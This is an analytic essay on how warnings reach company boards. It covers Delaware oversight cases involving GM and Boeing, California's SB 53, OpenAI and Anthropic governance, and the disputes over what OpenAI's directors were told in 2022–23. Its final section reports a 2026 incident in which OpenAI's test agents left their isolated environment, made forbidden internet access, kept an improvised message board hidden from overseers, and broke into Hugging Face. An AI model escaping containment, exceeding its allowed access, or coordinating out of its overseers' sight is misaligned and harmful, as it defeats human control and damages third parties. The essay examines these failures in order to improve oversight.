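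But officers are liable only if they act in bad faith, so a manager who sincerely thinks a test result is unimportant does not breach the duty by leaving it out of a board paper. Directors who have no reason to doubt an officer can usually rely on what that officer says. The judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's own directors in March 2023. Delaware law can therefore punish managers who deceive the board and directors who never ask questions, but it does little about honest misjudgment, which accounts for much of what went wrong at NASA.

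### Why the GM suit failed and the Boeing suit survived

Both cases were derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf to make its directors repay the company's losses. The right to sue belongs to the company, so the shareholders first have to show that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. They usually argue that most of the directors would probably be liable themselves. A judge considers this before any trial and assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true. Whether the judge dismisses the suit or lets it proceed, the ruling therefore does not establish whether the directors were well informed.

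The shareholders' case against GM relied heavily on Anton Valukas's report. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2015), Valukas found that no single board committee was responsible for all vehicle safety issues. GM's rules did not require its lawyers or engineers to report serious defects to the board, and the board rarely discussed individual recalls.

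But GM's directors did have a reporting system. In August 2010 they created a Finance and Risk Committee, whose charter covered how staff passed information about risks upward, and that October they created the post of chief risk officer. The committee heard that managers would report "priority risks" to the board or one of its committees, and in December the new officer put two people in charge of reporting on quality problems. The shareholders pointed out that the committee had also heard in October that GM lacked "a consistent and structured approach" to important risks. They added that GM later abolished the committee.

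The judge, Sam Glasscock, dismissed the suit. Insurance Journal's *GM Directors Off the Hook; Court Nixes Investors' Lawsuit Over Ignition Switch* (2015) quotes his conclusion that the shareholders had not shown the "existence of red flags that the board consciously ignored". On appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasons in a short order, *In Re General Motors Company* (2016). A legal blog post, The Race to the Bottom's *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts*, objected that this left directors with no duty to create a "better" reporting system, which is a fair description of the result. GM's system failed for years to bring a deadly defect to the board, but the law required little more of the directors than an attempt to have a system, and they had made one.

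Boeing's shareholders alleged that its board had not tried to oversee airplane safety. They said that before the Lion Air crash in October 2018, no board committee was responsible for safety, the directors did not discuss it regularly, and managers were not required to report on it. They also accused the directors of ignoring warnings between that crash and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019. The D&O Diary (2021), a blog about directors' liability, reports that Judge Morgan Zurn allowed the suit to proceed on both grounds.

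Zurn also decided a later suit against Boeing's directors, after a panel called a door plug blew off one of its planes in January 2024.

| What the judge considered | GM ignition switch | Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing door plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible | One for finance and risk, but none for all vehicle safety issues | None for airplane safety | One for aerospace safety |
| Regular discussion of safety | The board received various reports but rarely discussed individual defects | None before the first crash, according to the complaint | At every board meeting |
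| Specific warning to the directors | None about the switch until February 2014 | The first crash | None clear enough, in the judge's view |
| Ruling | Dismissed in 2015 | Allowed to proceed in 2021 | Dismissed in 2026 |

The boards of GM and Boeing were more alike than the rulings suggest, since neither had a committee devoted to the safety of its main product. But GM had a committee that was supposed to check how risks were reported, and Boeing's directors knew about the first crash. *Marchand* was also decided between the two rulings. A judge applying it to GM today might ask whether the board had a system for monitoring vehicle safety in particular, not just risk in general, and the directors' defense would be weaker.

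The parties settled the 737 MAX suit before trial, and the court approved the settlement in March 2022. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create the Aerospace Safety Committee, have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, and separate the roles of chief executive and board chair.

### More reports and another accident

By the time the door plug came off at 15,000 feet, Boeing's directors were receiving far more information about safety. The new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about every six weeks. Under Boeing's reporting system, the board or the committee was meant to hear of a significant safety incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

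The shareholders used these reports against the directors, filling 95 pages of their complaint with what they called red flags, including an inexperienced workforce, defective parts from a supplier and debris left inside planes. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected this argument in August 2026. Zurn wrote that a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith, and must concern the same kind of misconduct that later caused the harm. Most of the reports described general risks and what managers were doing about them. Others left out important details. For example, the directors had heard that the Federal Aviation Administration had opened investigations, but the complaint did not show that they knew what the investigations were about.

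Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at a law firm that represented the defendants, stressed how much the ruling defers to directors. There is good reason for this, because if every report could become evidence of bad faith, directors would be safer asking for fewer. But frequent reporting now protects directors from liability even if it doesn't make the planes safer. NASA headquarters received a full briefing on the O-ring damage in August 1985, was advised that it was safe to keep flying, and continued the flights.

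Zurn also distinguished business risks, which directors have wide discretion to accept, from the risk of breaking the law, which they may not knowingly allow. The distinction could matter for AI companies because, without a law on the subject, a board that released a dangerous model might argue it had only made a bad business decision. In California, a large developer can now be fined for violating its own published safety framework, so a warning that staff are not following the framework is also a warning that the company may be breaking the law. This is an inference from the two sets of rules, and a Delaware judge might disagree.

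### What California requires AI companies to tell their directors

The California law, SB 53, passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that train the most powerful AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

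The directors are supposed to receive "the disclosures and responses" themselves, which seems to rule out giving them only a manager's summary. The monthly updates may also reduce silence among people who believe that nobody will act. Because the directors receive the reports on a schedule, no manager first has to decide that a particular report is important enough to send them.

However, the process covers few people and few dangers. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can use it, so an engineer in another department who notices something strange may not qualify. The employee must also believe in good faith that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This generally means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure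 more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

The quarterly rule also doesn't apply to concerns raised in a meeting or an ordinary e-mail. Most employees raise most concerns this way, as Rodney Rocha did when he requested pictures of Columbia's wing. A quarterly report would also have been far too slow for a 16-day shuttle flight.

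SB 53 protects covered employees against retaliation. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to a demotion, for instance, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted the employee anyway. The state can also seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that makes false statements about its safety framework or fails to report a critical incident. The violations listed for that penalty do not include failing to pass employees' reports to the directors.

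Little is known about how employees have used these rules. From January 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary may omit reports that stayed inside a company, so the public may never learn how often directors received such reports.

### The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI is a nonprofit that controls a company. The nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. When OpenAI restructured its business in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California were therefore able to obtain promises about who would oversee safety.

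OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the board had dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee consisted of four directors, including Altman, and five members of staff, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, Altman left the committee and the board gave it authority to oversee safety practices.

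The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27, 2025, keeps the committee in the nonprofit and sets out its powers:

- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- It has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the company and the nonprofit.
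- Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about safety and security.

When deciding safety questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments.

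These powers are stronger than those of most board committees, but the chair's right to information depends on what the company's directors receive. If managers don't tell those directors about an incident, this clause doesn't entitle the chair to hear about it either. The committee can ask questions under its general power of oversight, but it first has to suspect that there is something to ask about. The memorandum doesn't list incidents that managers must report to the committee or set a deadline like Boeing's 24 hours. The contract between the company and the nonprofit may do both, but OpenAI had not published the terms by September 2026.

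SB 53 may partly fill this gap. If employees' anonymous reports go to the company's directors every quarter, the memorandum entitles the committee chair to see them too.

### Two requests for delay

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified about its work in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign report by lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", that the committee's requests for more information had also delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

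This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. It also weakens an earlier criticism by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. But the testimony comes from the committee's chair, and the critics say that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. Kolter was talking about models that managers had brought to the committee for review, so his testimony is little evidence of whether managers report problems that arise in training or testing, long before a release. The critics ask, for example, whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models before the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face.

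Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee can investigate much on its own. Its members are all part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, that may be because the nonprofit's board never asked for any.

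When the critics wrote their report in September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Those directors can hear directly what the company's board hears, but this also means that nearly everyone overseeing the company helps to run it. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum's remedy is to train them annually on their separate duties to each board, with the company's own chief compliance officer giving part of the training.

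Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. His answer is weak evidence for that, because the question was whether the nonprofit had its own staff for safety research.

OpenAI has dealt with part of the complaint about overlapping boards. Later in September the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government's center for AI standards. He will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The foundation said its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge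 prevailing assumptions". The announcement did not mention staff for the committee.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors not sit on the company's board. California's version requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not, but it could also mean anyone on the board at the deadline. His appointment serves the rule's purpose under either reading.

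### Anthropic's trust and board

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with a public mission and the interests of people its work affects. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

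Anthropic's trustees choose most of its board, whereas OpenAI's committee can directly stop a particular model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and that the founders had helped to select the first ones. He had not seen any explicit rule requiring Anthropic's board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and the committee can then intervene.

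Anthropic has no explicit rule, but its directors could still stop a release because Delaware law gives a board authority over the whole business. They would first need to know of a reason to do so, and they depend on Anthropic's managers and on whatever employees report under SB 53 for that information. The trustees can replace most of the board, but that power is useful only if they learn that the directors ignored a warning or never received it.

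## What OpenAI's directors were not told in 2022 and 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees threatened to resign, and Altman was back the following Tuesday. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, have since testified that they could not rely on him to keep them informed. Their complaints include four episodes about the release of AI models:

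- OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling them.
- Altman told them that a safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had reportedly approved one.
- He did not tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.
- He told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had exempted a later model from the panel's review. Murati says this was untrue.

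The panel was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release. OpenAI did not yet have the Safety and Security Committee that can now delay a model, so the whole board of directors was responsible for overseeing safety. Three of the directors, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also helped run the company, so when witnesses say that "the board" did not know something, they mean the outside directors.

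### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had donated $38 million to OpenAI. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the organization's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Lawyers questioned former directors and executives under oath in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, watched parts of those depositions in May 2026. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker that drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

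Heath, *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, a collection of excerpts from the court file, includes a passage of McCauley's deposition that covers all four episodes. A lawyer named six incidents and asked whether each had contributed to Altman's dismissal, and McCauley agreed each time. Besides the four episodes, the lawyer named Altman's alleged stalling over adding an AI safety expert to the board and a false claim that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.

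McCauley's answers are good evidence of why she voted as she did, but weaker evidence of what happened, because the lawyer supplied the descriptions and she only had to say yes. She knew at first hand what Altman had not told her, but could only have learned from others what the safety panel had decided or what OpenAI's lawyers had advised.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She had seen screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not hearing about things.

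Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reasons to help his case. But Toner and McCauley, who have no such ties, gave the same account under oath, so the lack of board communication is well established.

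A court report by Local News Matters (2026) says Toner stated that the board did not know about "ChatGPT-4" beforehand. This is probably a mistake for ChatGPT, the name other reporters heard. According to Toner's deposition, the directors had already seen a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022.

The outside directors were not told about the decision to launch ChatGPT. No witness has described a test result or warning about ChatGPT that managers knew of but directors did not, so the omission did not suppress a risk finding. Altman could also have thought the launch too minor to mention, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and few boards approve every product their company releases.

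Still, directors who don't know that a launch is coming can't ask what the tests found, so the board would have had no occasion to hear about an alarming result. Toner's lack of surprise also reflects poorly on the board, because it suggests that directors expected not to be told. She had been a director for about a year by then, and the board seems to have had no dependable way of learning about releases except from the people making them. Trying to set one up was part of its oversight duty.

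### Three enhancements and one approval

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described the second episode in a book about Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from that book, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

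Hagey relied on accounts from insiders, and McCauley's deposition adds limited sworn support. The lawyer asked her about Altman's "representation" that the panel had approved all three, and she said it was a factor in his dismissal. For two of the other incidents, the lawyer used the word "misrepresentation". McCauley's testimony therefore shows that the statement mattered to her, but the claim that it was false depends mainly on what Toner found out and on Hagey's sources.

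If Hagey's account is right, this was a false assurance, which can do more damage than an omission. A director who hears that the safety panel approved a new feature has less reason to ask whether anyone has checked it than a director who has heard nothing.

How serious Altman's misstatement was depends on what had happened to the other two enhancements. If the panel had examined and rejected them, the rejection was a warning that his statement kept from the board. If the panel hadn't finished its review, there was no finding to hide, and Altman had overstated the review's progress. Both possibilities are consistent with only one enhancement having been approved. It is also unclear what Altman knew. He may have repeated something a colleague told him, or counted approvals he expected as already given. Showing deliberate suppression would require a message or a witness proving that he knew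 the real number when he spoke.

### The test in India

Microsoft ran the Indian test in 2022, trying GPT-4 in its Bing search engine on users without their knowledge, according to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint panel.

*OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the investigation, quotes its account of how McCauley found out. She was leaving a board meeting when an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine on the record that the breach had been "kind of completely ignored".

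This is the better supported of the two episodes about GPT-4. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's failure to disclose the test was a reason for dismissing him, and Toner testified that she had learned of a Microsoft release that the panel had not approved. The evidence does not show when Altman found out about the test. Madhyamam also reports that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time. If Altman still had not heard of it when he briefed the board, he omitted nothing. However, somebody at OpenAI had apparently advised Microsoft not to run the test, and an ordinary employee knew enough to call it a breach, so it would be odd if the chief executive knew less.

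According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the tested model did not pose a huge risk. She objected to the precedent, because she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". Musk's lawyers had called her, which makes her concession about the risk more credible. Mowshowitz believes the test had lasting effects, by putting "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's chatbot, into text that later models learned from, but no witness established this.

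Campbell's two points are compatible. A harmless model can reveal a serious weakness in the process for checking dangerous ones, much as a shuttle that landed safely could still have damaged O-rings. The test showed that OpenAI's partner could release a model without waiting for the panel. The outside directors needed to know this, especially since Altman was citing the panel's approvals to them around the same time. The Indian test therefore counts as a mild internal risk finding, but the ChatGPT launch does not.

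McCauley learned of the breach only because an employee happened to speak to her after a meeting. Without that conversation, this might have been simply a failure to escalate, with staff discussing a breach that no outside director had heard of.

### What Altman told Murati

The last episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She said Altman's claim was false and that she had checked with Jason Kwon, the colleague whose legal opinion was in question. AI Directory reports that she then made sure the model went through the board anyway.

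Other witnesses described the same events differently:

| Witness | Account of GPT-4 Turbo | How the witness knew |
|---|---|---|
| Murati | Altman gave her a false account of the legal advice, and she had the model reviewed | She dealt with Altman and Kwon herself |
| McCauley | Altman misrepresented the legal advice | She saw screenshots |
| Toner | OpenAI released the model without the panel's review, and Altman told the board that it needed none | Local News Matters does not report her basis |
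| Sutskever | He wrote in 2023 that Altman had lied to Murati, but does not know whether the panel reviewed the model | Murati told him and gave him screenshots |

Murati and Toner can't both be right about whether the review took place, unless it happened after the release or was incomplete. Murati was in charge of technology and says she arranged it, so her account is more reliable on this point. The Business Insider article *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* adds to the confusion by reporting that McCauley said GPT-4 Turbo launched in India, which seems to merge two episodes a year apart.

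Murati's testimony is the best evidence of a false statement in any of the four episodes, because she heard the statement and then checked it. But it shows only that Altman and Kwon told her different things, which could have been the result of an honest misunderstanding. A lawyer might say that a contract doesn't strictly require a review of an updated model, and a hurried executive might repeat this as "legal says we don't need one". Sworn testimony from Kwon would help settle whether there was a misunderstanding.

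Whatever Altman intended, the risk was that a new model would be released unchecked. Nobody has reported that the panel or anyone else found GPT-4 Turbo dangerous. By Murati's account, the safeguard worked because she did not take Altman's word for it. The statement she described misled her, not the directors, although Toner's account would mean that Altman told them something similar.

### Sutskever's memos

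The directors learned of the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo through Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he says he sent the three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) a 52-page memo in 2023. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and one section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

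OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how he knew all this. The screenshots in the section on the safety panel had all come from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, adding that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But he did not withdraw the accusation, and when Eddy asked whether he had discovered facts that changed his view, he said no.

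So neither the memo nor McCauley's recollection of the screenshots corroborates Murati's account, since Murati was the source for both. The screenshots could be stronger evidence than anyone's memory of them if they show Altman's and Kwon's own words.

The memo named colleagues whom the directors might want to question. Sutskever did not know whether the directors had questioned any of them, and thought the board had rushed the whole process because it was inexperienced. The directors lost support as a result. According to Khaleej Times, Murati wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification, although she had supplied much of the board's evidence.

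Sutskever's testimony also suggests how difficult it was to criticize Altman inside the company. He sent the memo as a disappearing e-mail because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear". He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman. This resembles organizational silence, except that the silent person was himself a director. During that time, the outside directors lacked a fellow director's opinion as well as information from Altman.

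Farrow and Marantz had access to Sutskever's memos and to notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, they wrote that neither collection contains a "smoking gun" and that each incident on its own might "be greeted with a shrug". Sutskever and Toner both relied on the pattern of incidents. Such a pattern can be convincing when separate witnesses report separate incidents, but it is weaker evidence when one person supplied many of the examples, as Murati did for the memo.

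### Altman's reply

Altman testified on May 12, 2026, and rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. He said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

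These general denials do not explain why the outside directors heard about ChatGPT from Twitter or what Kwon had really advised, so they leave the specific accounts mostly unanswered. The omissions don't confirm those accounts, since a witness under cross-examination answers the questions lawyers choose to ask.

OpenAI dismissed the lawsuit as sour grapes from a competitor, because Musk owns a rival AI developer, xAI. That is a fair reason to be careful with how Musk's lawyers selected and framed the evidence, but a weaker reason to doubt the witnesses, several of whom had interests on both sides. Murati runs a rival company, but she wanted Altman to keep his job. Sutskever also founded a rival, but he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his legal fees. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion",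 better than xAI's, but her answer isn't evidence of what Altman told his directors.

### The law firm's review in 2024

After Altman's return, a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI said the firm had found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI also said that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

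The review's reported conclusion is compatible with the four episodes involving product releases that McCauley listed as reasons for her vote. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he told them about safety reviews without thinking that any product was unsafe. Toner described the reasons similarly, and Ortutay and O'Brien quote her saying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati also called her criticism of him "completely management related", according to Peters.

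The public can't find out whether WilmerHale's lawyers investigated the episodes or what they found, because the investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's account of the New Yorker article. By contrast, outsiders could at least check Anton Valukas's report on General Motors. OpenAI's directors received WilmerHale's findings in oral briefings. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received a briefing, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some unnamed directors said that questions about the review might make another investigation necessary.

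People who were there disagree about how independent the review was. McCauley had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. There is no text to examine, so the review is slight evidence for or against Altman on these episodes.

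### What the trial decided

The jury sided with OpenAI. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit mission, not what Altman told his directors or Murati, so the outcome does not clear Altman in any of the four episodes.

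Musk's side paid David Schizer, a law professor, to testify about nonprofit governance. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo asked him to assume that a chief executive had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely claimed that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion is about how serious the conduct would be and is not evidence that it occurred. By Murati's account, part of the assumption was wrong, because the model did go through the panel.

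### The five questions applied

| Question | ChatGPT launch | Three enhancements | India test | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the information? | Altman and the staff who prepared the launch | The safety panel | Microsoft and some OpenAI employees | Kwon, who knew what he had advised |
| Did they see it as a danger? | There is no sign that they did | Unclear, because the panel may have refused two enhancements or not finished reviewing them | Staff saw a breach of process, but Campbell saw no great risk in the model | There is no sign that anyone thought the model dangerous |
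| Did it reach someone with authority? | The outside directors found out after the launch | Toner found out later | McCauley found out from an employee | Murati found out by checking |
| Did anyone direct or choose its withholding? | Altman did not tell the outside directors, for reasons he may have thought innocent | Only if Altman knew that his statement was wrong, which is unproven | Only if Altman knew of the test when he briefed the board, which is likely but unproven | Murati says Altman's statement was false, but his intent is unproven |
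| Who ended up misled? | The outside directors were uninformed, but nobody is known to have told them anything false | The outside directors | The outside directors, and the users in India | Murati, and by Toner's account the directors |

The fourth question is especially important here because Altman, unlike Ray DeGiorgio at GM, led the company. If he knowingly hid a risk finding from the outside directors, that was a cover-up in the narrow sense, even if nobody else took part.

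Only two of the episodes, the Indian test and the three enhancements, could count as deliberate suppression of a risk finding. In the ChatGPT launch Altman withheld a decision, and in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute he allegedly misstated legal advice about a model that nobody is known to have found dangerous. The Indian test was a real incident that the outside directors should have heard about from him. He most likely knew about it and did not tell them, though perhaps because he thought it unimportant. The three enhancements would be the gravest case, since the directors received a specific assurance about safety that was reportedly wrong, but this episode also has the thinnest public evidence. The Deployment Safety Board's dated decisions on the enhancements, together with whatever Altman had received about them before the meeting, would resolve most of the doubt.

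## Missed warnings before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen models doing forbidden things since May. They restarted the tests on July 7, two days after finding signs of a break-in on one of OpenAI's internal services.

The former directors' complaints about 2022 and 2023 mostly concerned what Sam Altman had told them. In 2026 the warnings came from a research team, automatic alarms and two employees who wrote to top executives. These warnings failed in different ways. OpenAI described most of them in an August technical report, but the employees' e-mails became public only because the New York Times saw them.

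### From the first sightings to the disclosure

The models worked as agents, each carrying out a task on its own with tools such as a command line. OpenAI ran many of them at once and meant to keep them apart. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
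| June 27 | A security alarm went off on the research network | Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents crashed an internal service | Responders found signs of a takeover, shut the service down, rebuilt it and closed the gaps they knew of |
| July 7 | Tests of hacking ability resumed | |
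| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | Nobody noticed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another alarm went off | Staff investigated and began shutting the tests down |
| July 20 | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |
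| July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |

On May 26, before the July break-in, agents in an unrelated experiment had already posted material on Hugging Face's site using login credentials that other people had left exposed. OpenAI has no evidence that the two events were connected. OpenAI did not say whether the team that noticed forbidden internet access around that time knew which site the agents had reached.

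OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in. Until then, each company had been investigating its own part of the incident.

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. By comparison, General Motors took about 20 months to report a defect it understood. The comparison is slightly generous to OpenAI, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI probably could not have kept the secret for long. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to hide the break-in after July 20, but the eight weeks before that date raise harder questions.

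### What the leaders had not heard

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. These are two different failures, and OpenAI's report contains evidence of both.

In May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board. On June 27, responders on a different team linked the alarm to the same board. OpenAI wrote that more than a week later, in early July, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This was an escalation failure, because people at OpenAI had the information but it had not reached the leaders who were deciding how to respond to the crash.

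The statement also covers only one group of leaders at one moment. It does not establish what the heads of research or the top executives knew, or whether the team in May understood what it was looking at.

The leaders' ignorance affected the repair. They treated the crash as a security hole in one piece of software. Their staff removed a shared password, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild also removed the message board. But some of the models had been trained while the board existed, and within about a day of the restart their agents had found another way to leave one another notes. A leader who knew that the agents had been cooperating for weeks would have had good reason to doubt that closing one hole was enough.

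OpenAI's report does not explain why the staff who knew about the board did not tell those leaders. Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. One plausible innocent explanation is that the test was supposed to measure how well models could hack, so a responder who traced an alarm to it could easily have concluded that the test was working. OpenAI also says that this kind of behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so the security staff and the researchers may each have thought the matter belonged to the other group.

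The June 27 advice is harder to classify than the silence that followed it, because it is unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves. If they could, the warning reached someone with authority, who misjudged it. Otherwise, it should have gone further up. OpenAI has promised to define which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must be involved and who may pause a test, which suggests that these rules were unclear in June. It is also building a tool to halt such tests quickly, so stopping one may have been harder than it sounds.

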